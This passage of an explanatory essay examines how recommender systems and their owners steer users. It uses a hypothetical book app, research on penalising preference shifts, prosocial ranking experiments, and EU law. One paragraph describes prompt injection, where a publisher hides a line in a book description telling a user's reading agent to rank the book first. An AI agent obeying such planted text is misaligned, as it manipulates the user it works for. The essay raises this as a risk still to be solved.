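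Tech Policy Press' *It's time to rethink the assumptions that guide the design of tech platforms* recommends a different standard, based on Amartya Sen's idea of capabilities. Sen rejects both the claim that we should simply maximise welfare and the claim that welfare consists in satisfied preferences. Under his approach, a designer would consider what people are able to do as well as what they actually do. For the book app, this might mean asking whether a reader could easily find history books if she wanted them, even in a month when she bought only thrillers.

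Khosrowi and Beck's criticism also applies to critics who say that the boost costs readers $216, because they assume that we can measure what a book is worth to a reader. The objections from autonomy and power don't depend on that figure, because they concern how readers came to decide and who could influence them.

Critics can also hold owners to their own claims, such as the heading "Recommended for you", without first deciding what welfare is. *A Right to Constructive Optimization* (Naudts, Helberger and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that the ideal of personalisation shouldn't "mask self-serving optimization". Holding owners to their claims gives readers a fairly clear complaint against variant (a), but it doesn't help them if the app makes no promise.

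### Editors and shopkeepers

A newspaper editor decides what goes on the front page, and a bookseller decides what goes in the window. If these choices are acceptable, why would it be wrong for an app to boost a book?

The comparison supports an owner's right to exercise judgement. A literary editor who gives a page to a novel she believes in is doing her job, even if most readers would have preferred a crossword. Shops also routinely promote their own brands, and customers expect them to.

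A company has to rank the titles in its app somehow, but that doesn't justify secretly favoring its own. An editor who filled the books page with novels from a publisher she secretly owned couldn't excuse herself by saying that she had to review something. Newspaper readers also see the same front page as each other, so they can compare it with a rival's and complain about it, but each reader of the app sees a different list, which makes it much harder to notice that the company's own titles always do well.

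People may also expect more from something called a "recommender" than from a shop window. A blog note from 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, traces the term to a special section that Paul Resnick and Hal Varian edited for a computing journal in 1997. The note argues that the name presented these systems as sources of advice, when people could also have seen them as means of influence.

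Hamilton accepts that newspapers and television have long had similar power. He thinks they deserve criticism on the same grounds, so for him the comparison doesn't excuse the app.

Shopkeepers can also do harm without misleading anyone. Pires et al. (2025), in *Recommender systems and competitive harm*, explain that a platform selling its own goods may lower prices but discourage outside sellers from innovating. They cite a model by Motta in which a platform that favours its own products can reduce total welfare, even if sellers could do without the platform. This gives competition authorities a reason to be interested in the book app, but it doesn't show that the app has wronged readers by undermining their autonomy.

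### Readers gain, and they can leave

Almost nobody wants to search a catalogue of several million books without help, and in the Netflix simulations people watched less when the recommendations were random. Owners also have good commercial reasons to recommend well. In a model by Ng (2025), more precise recommendations steer buyers towards better value, which makes sellers compete harder on price. The platform earns less on each sale but attracts more demand, so even a monopolist prefers precise recommendations, and competing platforms make theirs more precise still.

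This is a good defence of having a recommender, but to defend a boost, an owner would have to show that readers can't have the useful service without it. That could be true if the app would go bankrupt without the extra profit. Otherwise, the owner is like a restaurant that defends an undisclosed charge by saying that customers enjoyed their dinner.

Other models give less reason to trust the market. In *Inflated Recommendations*, Peitz and Sobolev (2025) find conditions under which a monopolist whose customers have different tastes recommends purchases that reduce welfare. In *Recommendation Power and Competition* (2025), they find conditions under which two competing firms both bias their recommendations. Shopping around can also have a drawback, since recommendations in Ng's model become less precise if consumers search across several platforms.

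The owner can reasonably reply that readers who dislike the boost can use another app, provided that other apps are good and readers know about the boost. In variant (a), they don't know. Even people who have a choice between algorithms may not value the better one enough. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, asked experimental subjects to make choices with the help of personalised algorithms and then measured what they would pay for a better one. On average, they would pay only 15 cents more for each extra dollar of estimated gain. On the invented figures, the boost costs each reader about 22 cents. If readers behaved like Schleef's subjects, they would pay about 3 cents to avoid it, which would probably not deter the owner.

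Hamilton gives two further reasons why leaving isn't enough. Some services, such as Google's, are so common in ordinary life that avoiding them could mean giving up almost all use of the internet, even at work. People who leave a social network also still live under the politicians its remaining users elect. Neither reason applies to someone who switches apps to buy a thriller, but the second would apply if the app were boosting a candidate's memoir.

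### What readers agree to

Critics sometimes underrate consent as a defence. Ashton and Franklin oppose preventing recommenders from ever changing users' preferences, because in many situations users consent to the change. Someone who joins a wine club, for example, may well hope it will change her taste in wine.

Terms of service rarely provide this sort of consent. People can't agree to something they have misunderstood, and *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) reports research by Dokoupil and Peska showing that users' beliefs about recommenders' goals differ substantially from what the systems optimise. Susser and colleagues add that telling people that someone is manipulating them doesn't neutralise the effect, because they would also need to know who is doing it, how and why. A notice that explained all this would be long, and few people would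 read it.

The label in variant (b) is short, but it concerns only one practice and appears when the reader is choosing. She learns from it who placed B higher, and she can probably guess why. If she buys B anyway, she has consented fairly fully to the purchase, but not necessarily to the ranking, because the app offers her no list without the boost. She can only scroll past B or leave.

She also can't learn from the label what months of boosted thrillers might do to her tastes. Graff discusses this limit in the case of Alice. If the network told Alice that it showed her the concert because her activity suggested an interest in livelier evenings, she could consider whether she really had that interest. This would help her act for a good reason, but she might still go out every night and neglect her French.

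### Boosts with good motives

A boost may also benefit people other than the reader. Lazar and his co-authors point out that recommenders based only on behaviour leave little room for a society's values. Few people would object if a platform put a flood warning at the top of every feed in the affected town, even though most users would rather watch something else.

In general, an owner who boosts something for the public's benefit, such as a flood warning, should be able to announce it. If the plan would fail once people knew about it, the owner needs a much better justification. Some details may have to stay secret. A platform that published its exact rule for demoting spam would help spammers evade it, but it can still tell users that it demotes spam.

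A good aim also doesn't give someone the authority to pursue it. Lazar argues that we should ask what power is for, how its holders use it and who has the authority to use it. An owner who promotes a politician's memoir may believe that the country needs her, but nobody has authorised him to decide this for a million readers. A public broadcaster has a stronger claim to the authority to promote local authors if it has a public remit and is accountable for how it fulfils that remit. Even then, somebody has to decide what counts as good promotion. *A public service media perspective on the algorithmic amplification of cultural content* observes that studies showing that recommenders favour certain genres don't provide guidance on this.

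Paternalistic boosts, which aim at the reader's own good, are harder to judge. Hamilton repeats Pettit's remark that an alcoholic may thank you for locking the drinks cupboard. The lock limits what he can do, but it protects his choice to stay sober. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper about social robots, similarly suggests that influence can be acceptable if it serves the user's own goals, is transparent and leaves room for informed refusal. Giving people only what they find comfortable can also fail them. The paper adds that a therapy robot can manipulate patients by keeping them engaged through avoiding difficult but necessary exercises.

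If a reader tells an app that she wants to read more poetry, and it openly boosts poetry, it is helping her do what she decided to do. An app that boosts poetry because its owner thinks everyone should read more of it is serving the owner's goal, even if he is right.

### The secret favour and the labelled advertisement

The quiet boost in variant (c) serves the owner's idea of what is good for readers. The owner doesn't know whether Maya has set aside the winter for a history of Rome, and if she has, even an excellent book may distract her from it. She can't weigh the owner's reasons, because she doesn't know that it has any. On Susser and colleagues' account this harms her even if she loves B, although the harm from one book is small. The owner could reply that B would do her a great deal of good and that she would ignore it if she knew about the boost. But then the owner is relying on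 her being unable to judge for herself, and there is no emergency that might excuse this.

The labelled boost in (b) is easier to defend, even though the owner's motive is less admirable, being only to make more profit. In the earlier hypothetical test, 72 of the 96 extra sales per thousand readers still happened when readers saw the label. Those buyers can't complain that the app misled them about the boost. They may have bought a book that suits them less, and the publisher of A may have a complaint about competition. The owner could answer most of the readers' remaining complaint by also offering a list without the boost.

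Variant (a) lacks the good motive of (c) and the openness of (b), and the owner can't plausibly say that the reader agreed. It is wrong on Susser and colleagues' grounds, though only slightly for each purchase. In (d), the owner may not have known that the algorithm favoured B, so on Graff's view the question is whether the owner should have foreseen a risk to readers' autonomy when it chose yearly spending as the target.

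The owner in (c) could remove most of the objection to its boost by telling readers why it put B first, and it would lose almost nothing by doing so.

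## Design methods for limiting unwanted influence

An owner may steer users' preferences without meaning to, because an algorithm can learn that changing those preferences brings in more money. Some computer scientists therefore treat harmful influence as a design problem. They ask what an owner should measure, and what the system should be set to maximise, if the owner wants to leave people's preferences alone or change them only for the better.

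### Predicting how a recommender would change its users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) note in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that engagement, a usual measure of success, doesn't count changes in users' preferences as good or bad. They propose that before launching a new recommender, its owner should predict how it would shift users' preferences, compare this with a shift the owner considers safe, and penalise the difference during training.

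The method represents a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and the item the user picks as a matching list, xₜ. Suppose the numbers stand for history and thrillers, and Maya's preferences are (0.8, 0.2). An item's value to her is xₜ · uₜ, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A pure thriller, (0, 1), is worth 0.2 to her.

Nobody can observe uₜ directly, so a neural network estimates it from records that platforms already keep of the lists each user saw and what the user picked. Training adjusts the network until the preferences it estimates would make the user's actual next choice likely. For this, the researchers have to assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices. The Delft simulation of book readers also relied on an assumption about how preferences change, but here the network learns that from the data.

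Designers can then use the trained network to test a recommender that hasn't been launched. The recommender produces a list, the network predicts what the user would pick from it, and the program adds this simulated choice to the user's history and repeats the process. The average of many runs is a forecast of how users' preferences would change.

To compare the forecast with a safe shift, let vₜ be the preferences the user would have had after the safe shift. The distance between the two is

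D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · vₜ]

where E is the expected value and Σₜ adds up the time steps. The distance is large if users pick things that they value now but wouldn't have valued after a safe shift.

Carroll and colleagues use two versions of vₜ. One is the user's initial preferences, u₀. The other, nₜ, is the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random, which they call the "natural" shift. If an owner subtracts α times the first distance and β times the second from engagement, the xₜ · uₜ terms combine, and dividing by 1 − α − β leaves the objective

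Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ + a(xₜ · u₀) + b(xₜ · nₜ)]

with a = α/(1 − α − β) and b = β/(1 − α − β). (This assumes that α and β add up to less than 1.) The penalty therefore amounts to a reward for recommending things that the user would also have valued without the recommender's influence. Penalties of one third each give a = b = 1, the equal weights that the researchers used.

In Maya's case, suppose random lists would shift her preferences to (0.6, 0.4), and months of thrillers would shift them to (0.3, 0.9). These numbers are also invented.

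| Value of one book to Maya | App keeps showing history | App has turned her into a thriller reader |
|---|---|---|
| By her preferences at the time | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| By her initial preferences | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| By her natural preferences | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Total | 2.2 | 1.5 |

A recommender that counts only engagement would shift her preferences, because engagement would then be 0.9 instead of 0.8. With the penalty, it would keep recommending history books.

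### How well the penalty worked in simulation

The researchers tested the method on simulated users because they needed to know the users' true preferences to check the estimates. The network learned from 7,500 records of ten choices each. The simulated users tended to drift towards preferences that they expected the recommender to satisfy. Some preferences also made users' choices more predictable, so a recommender could gain by shifting users towards those preferences.

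| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

(Some totals don't match their parts exactly because of rounding.)

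Without a penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement, but users judging by their initial preferences would have found their later choices worthless. The short-sighted recommender, which accounted only for the next choice, also shifted users' preferences, though less.

The penalty reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Few companies would agree with Carroll and colleagues that this is a slight expense. An owner that had never optimised for the long term would lose much less, because the penalised recommender's engagement is only about 8% below the short-sighted recommender's. The penalised recommenders' higher totals are less impressive than they look, because these recommenders were trained on that total.

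The researchers got these figures by training and scoring the recommenders on users' true preferences, but a real owner would have to rely on the network's estimates. When the researchers trained the long-term recommender on simulated choices instead, the network estimated a total of 7.17 for the unpenalised version, whose true total was 3.36, and 15.15 for the penalised version, whose true total was 15.52. The estimates correctly ranked the penalised version as safer, but the estimate for the harmful, unpenalised version was more than twice its true total. An owner could probably trust the estimates to compare two recommenders, but not to decide whether either was safe enough to launch.

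The method also defines a preference narrowly, as whatever explains the user's next choice, so it can't distinguish a reader who loves thrillers from one who keeps picking them and regrets it.

### What counts as a safe shift?

Neither baseline is neutral. If the owner uses initial preferences, the recommender is penalized for changing people's tastes, even those of a reader who joined a poetry app in order to change. The baseline also depends on when the owner starts measuring. If the book app boosted thrillers for a year before adopting the penalty, the "initial" preferences would include any taste for thrillers that the boost had created, and the penalty would discourage the recommender from changing it.

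Nobody can observe a user who has access to everything and can take it all in, so the random recommender stands in for one. Random lists remove the recommender's choices, but they still depend on what the catalogue contains. If publishers have responded to years of boosting by producing more thrillers, random lists will contain more thrillers too, and a drift towards them will count as natural. Random lists also differ from life without a recommender, in which Maya would ask her friends or read reviews.

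Carroll and colleagues accept that no list of safe shifts will be complete and that the method will penalise some harmless shifts. They combine the two baselines because a recommender that does fairly well by several imperfect standards is less likely to do something terrible. An owner could instead use the preferences a reader says she would like to have, but these meta-preferences can also change.

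In later work, Carroll and a different group of colleagues revisited the problem using the stories of Bob, the conspiracy theorist, and Charlie, the user of a therapy chatbot. They compared eight objectives for AI systems that can change the people they serve. Each objective either allowed some harmful influence or was so cautious that it also ruled out beneficial influence. They concluded that there may be no straightforward solution. An owner can still use the 2022 method as a warning system, as its inventors suggest, and have people investigate any recommender that moves users far from both baselines.

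### Ranking for stated values

In their work on building human values into recommenders, Stray, Halevy and colleagues start from values that people can state, such as users' well-being or the quality of public debate, rather than trying to keep preferences from changing. They ask how designers can measure these values and make a recommender serve them. The designer needs a signal for the value, such as survey answers or the output of a program that classifies posts, and can then give that signal a weight in the ranking score.

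Seth Lazar and three co-authors give two examples of such signals in the paper that defines considered preferences. Facebook replaced its single "like" with several emotional reactions, which show in more detail how people feel about a post. X's Community Notes are short corrections that users attach to posts, and X ranks them partly by whether reviewers with different political views approve of them. Designers call this "bridging" because it favours what divided groups agree on.

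Ranking by a value can change the order of a list as much as a boost can. Suppose the book app asks buyers a month later whether they are glad they read the book, and 50% of A's buyers and 80% of B's say yes. If the app ranks by the chance that a reader will buy a book and be glad of it, A scores 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 and B scores 0.24 × 0.80 = 0.192. B moves into first place, as it did with the multiplier of 1.5, and readers can understand why. The owner still has to choose which value to use, though, and could try several and keep one that favours its own titles.

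### Five rankers during an election

Jonathan Stray also led *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, which tested five rankings designed to reduce hostility between political groups. A panel of judges helped choose three of them from a competition, and the researchers added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed what participants saw on Facebook, Reddit and X on their computers. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the five rankings or to a control group that kept the platforms' own rankings. The final sample contained 9,386 people.

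| Ranker | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which, for example, a liberal took a typically conservative position |
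| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value |
| Add News | Inserted news on topics that interested the user, from 95 credible outlets with varied politics |

Taken together, the five rankers reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100, which is about how much it widens in two and a half years in the United States, on average. Part of the narrowing came from people cooling towards their own party, and not everyone would consider that an improvement.

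Only two rankers had a statistically significant effect on their own. Add News reduced the index by 0.044, and the ranker that also lowered toxic posts reduced it by 0.042. The effect is probably real, because all five estimates were in the same direction and the earlier X experiment by Piccardi and colleagues found a similar change. Without that support, one result that only just passes the usual 5% threshold wouldn't be very convincing, since the researchers had chosen ten main outcomes in advance. Trust in people generally also rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy between groups or support for political violence. They also found no effect on knowledge of the news, even among people who saw more news.

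The rankers reduced active time by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but increased it by about 19 seconds on X. The increase suggests that X's own ranking was not the best possible one for keeping people on the site. At least on computers, an owner might therefore be able to reduce hostility without reducing the time users spend on its site.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. An index of four survey questions fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers. Both added posts from accounts that people didn't follow, perhaps displacing posts they cared about. The ranker that raised bridging posts and lowered toxic ones had no significant effect on this index, which makes it the best of the five on these results.

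The experiment probably captured more than a first reaction, because it lasted six months and users tend to adjust to a new ranking within about three months. The researchers expect that the effect would be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, since it would also reach phones and give authors a reason to write differently. This is plausible, but an experiment on scattered individuals can't test it.

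### A campaign that retrained the recommender

A well-meant ranking can also backfire. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, by Luo, Yao and Zhang, describes a campaign in spring 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms. The company asked 28 celebrities to record clips, most of them under thirty seconds, telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a fixed amount to these clips' ranking scores for a randomly chosen tenth of users. The boost stopped for each user once one clip had appeared in their feed.

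The researchers compared 100,000 users who were eligible for the boost with 100,000 who were not. About 18% of eligible users received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. During the campaign week, the eligible group used the app 14.75% more at night and 2.18% more overall. The extra night use shrank but was still 3.6% eight weeks later, after the boost had ended.

Luo, Yao and Zhang think the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content, and corrected its estimate once those users responded to the reminders. Feeds changed in the following weeks, and categories that often appeared alongside celebrity videos tended to gain. Games, for instance, gained about 3.9% on their previous share, while books lost about 2.4%.

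The reminders might instead have worked as advertisements that gave people a taste for celebrities. This would explain some of the same data, but it would be a preference shift, whereas the researchers think the recommender discovered a taste that people already had. Users became more likely to play what the app recommended in almost every category, which fits discovery better because it is what we would expect if the system had learned more about their tastes. But the share of celebrity videos rose by only about 0.6% in the later weeks, which is odd if the system had mainly learned that users liked celebrities.

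Either way, a deliberate boost of at most one video per user led to weeks of learned steering in a direction the campaign was supposed to oppose. An owner who had checked only whether people watched the reminders would have called the campaign a success. A forecast of the kind Carroll and colleagues propose could be wrong in the same way if it left out how the recommender would change after launch. A platform could keep responses to boosted items out of its training data, but it would then lose what those responses revealed about users' real interests.

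### What users can ask for

Users could also tell the recommender what they want, so that it doesn't have to guess from their behaviour. On 13 October 2026 Meta brought its "Your Algorithm" feature to Facebook, after introducing it on Instagram. *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that people can describe in ordinary language what they want to see more or less of, and that the system may ask follow-up questions. A language model interprets the answers, and Meta says that recommendations change within the same session. *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) explains that users can also edit the list of interests that Facebook has inferred from their activity.

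Letting users state their goals is an advance for a reader who wants to learn to enjoy poetry, because she can tell the system so before she has clicked on any poems. Meta's *User Control*, an overview of the company's settings, describes the aim as putting users "in charge of the types of content" they see.

How much control users have depends on what happens when a request conflicts with their later behaviour. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, imagines someone who spends two weeks reading about an illness because a friend may have it. The friend turns out to be well, but the feed keeps showing her material about the illness. Facebook combines users' instructions with its existing signals, so if she asks to see no more about the illness and then opens one article on it, the system could start treating it as one of her interests again.

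Requests can also expire. Hutchinson reports that Facebook gives a newly added topic extra weight only for a limited period. On Threads, another Meta platform, a written request to the algorithm lasts three days, according to PPC Land's *meta lets threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. A short period suits someone following a football tournament, but not someone trying to stop watching videos about dieting.

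Trattner wants platforms to distinguish between showing less of a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice. He says a pause should last as long as the platform promised, whatever the user clicks on in the meantime, and the platform should explain what will fill the space. He adds that controls can't replace safe defaults, because many people never open the settings. Lazar and his co-authors also note that usually only a small minority use such controls.

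Owners also decide which requests users can make. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* reports that Instagram returned an error when the reporter tried to add "ads" to the list of things to see less of. The book app might let users ask for fewer thrillers, but probably not for fewer of the books that earn it the most money.

A boost may outweigh a user's request even when the app accepts it. Suppose Maya asks for fewer thrillers and the app halves B's score for her. With the multiplier of 1.5, B now scores 0.18, and A returns to first place with 0.30. But if the owner raised the multiplier above 2.5, B would be first again. Maya would see that her request hadn't worked and might think the software was bad at recognising thrillers.

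### An agent that works for the user

A more radical idea is to let software that the platform doesn't control choose what users see. Lazar and his co-authors propose language-model agents that would talk to users about what they want, look for material across the web and rank it. *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) calls them "Attention Guardians". Such an agent could judge a post by reading it, so it wouldn't need records of what millions of other people had clicked on. Earlier plans to let outside companies rank a platform's content have mostly stalled because platforms wouldn't share those records.

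*iAgent* (2025) describes a related design, in which an agent acts as a shield between the user and a platform's recommender. In the book app, such an agent could reorder the app's list by what Maya has asked for, which would undo the effect of the multiplier. But it couldn't restore a book the app had left off the list unless it could also search elsewhere.

The agent still has to find out what Maya wants. She won't describe every feature of every book she might like, and *iAgent* notes that many such agents use people's past interactions as memory. An agent that relies heavily on that memory could repeat the mistake of treating what she clicked on as what she wants.

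Sellers would also have a new way to interfere. Lazar and his co-authors list prompt injection, which means hiding instructions for a language model in the text it reads, among the problems still to solve. A publisher might add a line to a book's description telling any agent to put the book first. They think researchers can overcome this, but until that happens, an agent might free Maya from the app owner's influence while exposing her to manipulation by publishers.

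Platforms can also keep agents out. *Frontier AI Ethics* expects the major platforms to stop agents from browsing on users' behalf, and sees more hope in open networks such as Mastodon. Gamba and colleagues compare agents with ad blockers, which also promised to act for the user. In 2019 Google announced new rules for Chrome extensions. The rules didn't ban ad blockers, but made them less effective by limiting how extensions could filter what a page loads. Google gave security and performance as its reasons, but it also sells advertising. People can still use the older, stronger blockers by switching to Firefox.

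An agent's maker may also acquire interests that differ from the user's. The company behind Adblock Plus began letting "acceptable" advertisements through by default in 2011 and charged larger advertisers for a place on the approved list. A free reading agent could take money from publishers in the same way. If a platform builds Maya's agent, the same company would still control her recommendations, and Lazar and his co-authors expect the agent to inherit the platform's incentives.

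### When the owner wants the influence

Most of these methods need the owner's cooperation. The owner would have to run the forecast, accept the penalty, choose the values and honour the user's requests. Relying on the owner makes sense for learned steering, which an owner may not want and may not even know about. The methods are much less useful against variant (a) of the book app, where the owner applies the multiplier because it wants the result.

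A forecast of preference shifts could also help such an owner. Carroll and colleagues' network predicts how any recommender would shift its users' preferences, so it could show which boost would turn the most history readers into thriller readers. If the owner replaced the safe preferences in the objective with those of its ideal customer, training would reward the system for moving people towards that customer's preferences. Sparr's thesis shows that a designer can include political effects in the reward of a simulated recommender.

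The forecast would also leave a record. An owner who learned from it that a boost would probably change readers' tastes could no longer claim that the change was unforeseen. The record would help critics show what the owner knew, but it would also give a cautious owner a reason not to run the forecast.

User-side agents depend least on the owner's consent, since a user can install one without asking. They still need access that a hostile owner can restrict. The browser extension in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge shows that outsiders can reorder a feed on a computer against the platform's own priorities, but it couldn't change what participants saw on their phones, where most people use social media.

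### Is prosocial ranking deliberate steering?

The researchers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge prioritised items on purpose, by the same definition used for owners. They also wanted to change how people felt about their political opponents. This aim goes further than that of the book app's owner, who only wanted to sell more copies of B. Among the fifteen objectives that Franck and Peitz list, it belongs in the same group as a platform owner's wish to spread his own views.

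The researchers acknowledge that designing algorithms to shift attitudes "raises serious ethical and political questions", but say they want to make conflict more constructive, not remove it or enforce agreement. On Noggle's account this counts in their favour, because they were trying to improve people's feelings by standards they sincerely accept. But an owner who quietly promotes a politician he admires could defend himself in the same way.

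The researchers differ from such an owner mainly in their methods. Participants agreed to take part and could remove the extension at any time. The researchers stated in advance what they would measure, published the results, including the unwelcome ones, and stopped after six months. Participants knew they were in an experiment but not which ranking they had received, so the influence was partly hidden.

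If Facebook adopted the best of the five rankers, its users would get the same ranking but none of these protections, unless the company chose to provide them. On the hidden-influence account, using the ranker would count as manipulation if Facebook intended to conceal it, for the same reason as the quiet boost in variant (c). Facebook also couldn't justify the change by saying it made users happier, since the rankers as a group made people's reported experiences slightly worse.

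Facebook could announce the change and let people turn it off. We don't know how much of the effect would remain if it did, because the experiment didn't compare people who knew their ranker's purpose with people who didn't. A reader who knows that her feed favours compassionate posts can still find them persuasive, but she might also feel lectured and switch back.

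## What regulation of ranking priorities would require

An owner who wants to influence readers can ignore every design method for limiting influence, unless a law prevents this. Such a law could require the owner to tell readers about a boost, offer them another list, remove the boost, or check for unintended harm. Under any of these rules, regulators would need a way to find out what the owner had done.

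The European Union has rules of all these kinds. Many are in the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms. Its strictest duties apply only to "very large" platforms and search engines, which Peers (2026) describes as those that 10% of the EU's population visit each month. That is about 45 million people. A book app with a million readers would not have these duties, however it ranked its books.

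### Telling readers about the ranking

Article 27 of the DSA also applies to smaller platforms, though not to the smallest companies. It requires a platform to state the "main parameters" of its recommender in its terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. The article probably covers the book app if outside publishers list their own titles on it. The owner would then have to disclose the boost if it was one of the most significant criteria.

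The owner might claim that the boost is only a minor factor. The article sets no numerical test, but a regulator could ask how often the first book on a list would change if the owner removed the boost. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company title beats any outside book whose chance of a sale is less than 50% higher than its own. The owner could hardly call the boost minor if it changed the first book on 300 of every 1,000 lists, but would have a reasonable case if it changed only two.

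Few readers will see the disclosure because it is in the terms and conditions, so Article 27 helps journalists and rival publishers more than it helps Maya.

Rules on paid promotion come closer to requiring a label. Article 26 of the DSA requires platforms to mark advertisements and name the advertiser. EU consumer law bans traders from showing search results without disclosing that someone paid for a higher position. Neither rule covers the boost to B, because nobody pays the app for it. The consumer rule also applies only to search results, and readers see "Recommended for you" without searching for anything.

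A 2019 EU regulation on fairness towards businesses that sell through platforms dealt with self-preference directly. Article 7 required platforms to describe any advantage they gave their own goods, including in ranking, and the main commercial reasons for it. This description also went into the terms for sellers, so the publisher of A could learn about the boost but most readers would not. In November 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed repealing the regulation.

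General consumer law may be more useful against variant (a), where the app secretly boosts its own books for profit. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader misleads consumers by leaving out material information if the omission is likely to cause the average consumer to make a purchase they would not otherwise have made. The app could test this by showing some readers a label disclosing the boost. In the earlier example, 144 readers per thousand bought B without a label and 120 bought it with one, so about one in six buyers would not have bought it if they had seen the label. A court would have to decide whether that was enough to show a likely effect on the average consumer.

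The DSA doesn't require the app to tell A's publisher that the book has moved down. Under Article 17, platforms must give reasons for demoting an item only when they demote it for being illegal or breaking their terms, and A is legal and complies with the app's terms.

### Offering another list

Article 38 of the DSA requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a user. A chronological feed is one way to comply.

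An owner can comply with this rule and keep its boost. Suppose the book app adds a "Popular now" tab that shows everyone the same books in order of total sales, but the company multiplies the sales of its own titles by 1.5 there too. The tab uses no data about the individual reader, yet the company's books still rank higher than their sales alone would place them. A rule aimed at owners would have to require a list without the owner's priorities, whether or not that list used the reader's data.

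Even a list without the boost may come too late to undo its effect on some readers, as it may have for the people in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment who turned off X's ranked feed. Article 27 requires platforms that offer several rankings to make it easy to switch between them from the list itself, but it lets platforms choose the default, which many people never change.

### Banning some kinds of ranking

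The Digital Markets Act (DMA), another EU law from 2022, contains the clearest ban. It applies to gatekeepers, very large companies whose services many businesses depend on to reach customers. Article 6(5) prohibits a gatekeeper from ranking its own products and services more favourably than similar ones from other companies. It also requires gatekeepers to apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to ranking. In March 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Google's search results favoured Google's own services, such as shopping and hotel booking.

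If the book app's owner were a gatekeeper, Article 6(5) would probably ban the hidden boost for profit, the labelled boost and the quiet boost for readers' good. Neither a label nor a good motive makes the treatment of A and B equal. The ban probably wouldn't cover variant (d), where an algorithm set to maximise yearly spending learned to favour B, because the algorithm would equally favour an outside publisher's long series.

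The ban avoids the need to prove motive, but it covers only a few of the reasons owners depart from independent advice. Franck and Peitz conclude that the DMA does not regulate recommendation power "as such", but protects certain choices and access rights from it. An owner that boosts a politician's memoir from an outside publisher because it wants the politician to win isn't favouring its own product. The reported boost to Elon Musk's posts would also be hard to fit under Article 6(5), and in October 2024 the Commission decided not to designate X as a gatekeeper.

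An owner could also try to avoid the ban by changing the formula. If the app deletes the multiplier and ranks every book by expected profit, B still comes first, because the company earns $3 on it and only $2 on A. The new formula doesn't take into account who published either book. Article 13 of the DMA is meant to prevent this sort of evasion. It forbids contractual, commercial or technical behaviour that undermines compliance, including the use of behavioural techniques and interface design. Franck and Peitz discuss recommender design as a possible form of circumvention under this article. A regulator would still have to show that ranking by profit undermined the ban, since many shops take profit into account without trying to evade anything.

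The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) objects that the DMA lacks a basis in "measurable consumer harm" and gives the Commission standards too vague to show when a market is fair enough. The objection is reasonable for words such as "fair", but less so for a multiplier that applies only to the owner's products. Requiring proof of consumer harm in every case would also have drawbacks, because economists would argue about what each book was worth to its readers.

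Two other EU bans seem to cover manipulative ranking. One is Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025 and prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or does so in effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to decisions they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

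Variant (a) may meet most of these conditions for the readers who bought B only because they didn't know about the boost. It almost certainly fails the last one, because the worst outcome is that somebody buys a less suitable thriller. Under the Act's recitals, common and lawful commercial practices are also not in themselves harmful manipulation. Ordinary ranking is therefore outside the ban. A system that identified suicidal readers and recommended books that encouraged self-harm to them could well be inside it.

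Article 25 of the DSA has a lower threshold and doesn't mention significant harm. It bans platforms from designing or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users. But it excludes practices that EU consumer law already covers, which probably include a boost meant to sell books. A secret political boost on a social network is more likely to fall under the ban, but it is unclear whether the order of posts counts as part of how a platform operates its interface.

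### A duty to look for harm

Under Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, very large platforms have to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce them. They must do this every year and before introducing features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment has to consider how the design of the recommender contributes. Article 34 lists four groups of risks:

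- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
- negative effects on public debate, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

Preference shifts aren't on the list, so a very large book platform that turned history readers into thriller readers would have no obvious duty to report it. But a social network that made its users more hostile to their political opponents could hardly leave that out of its assessment of public debate.

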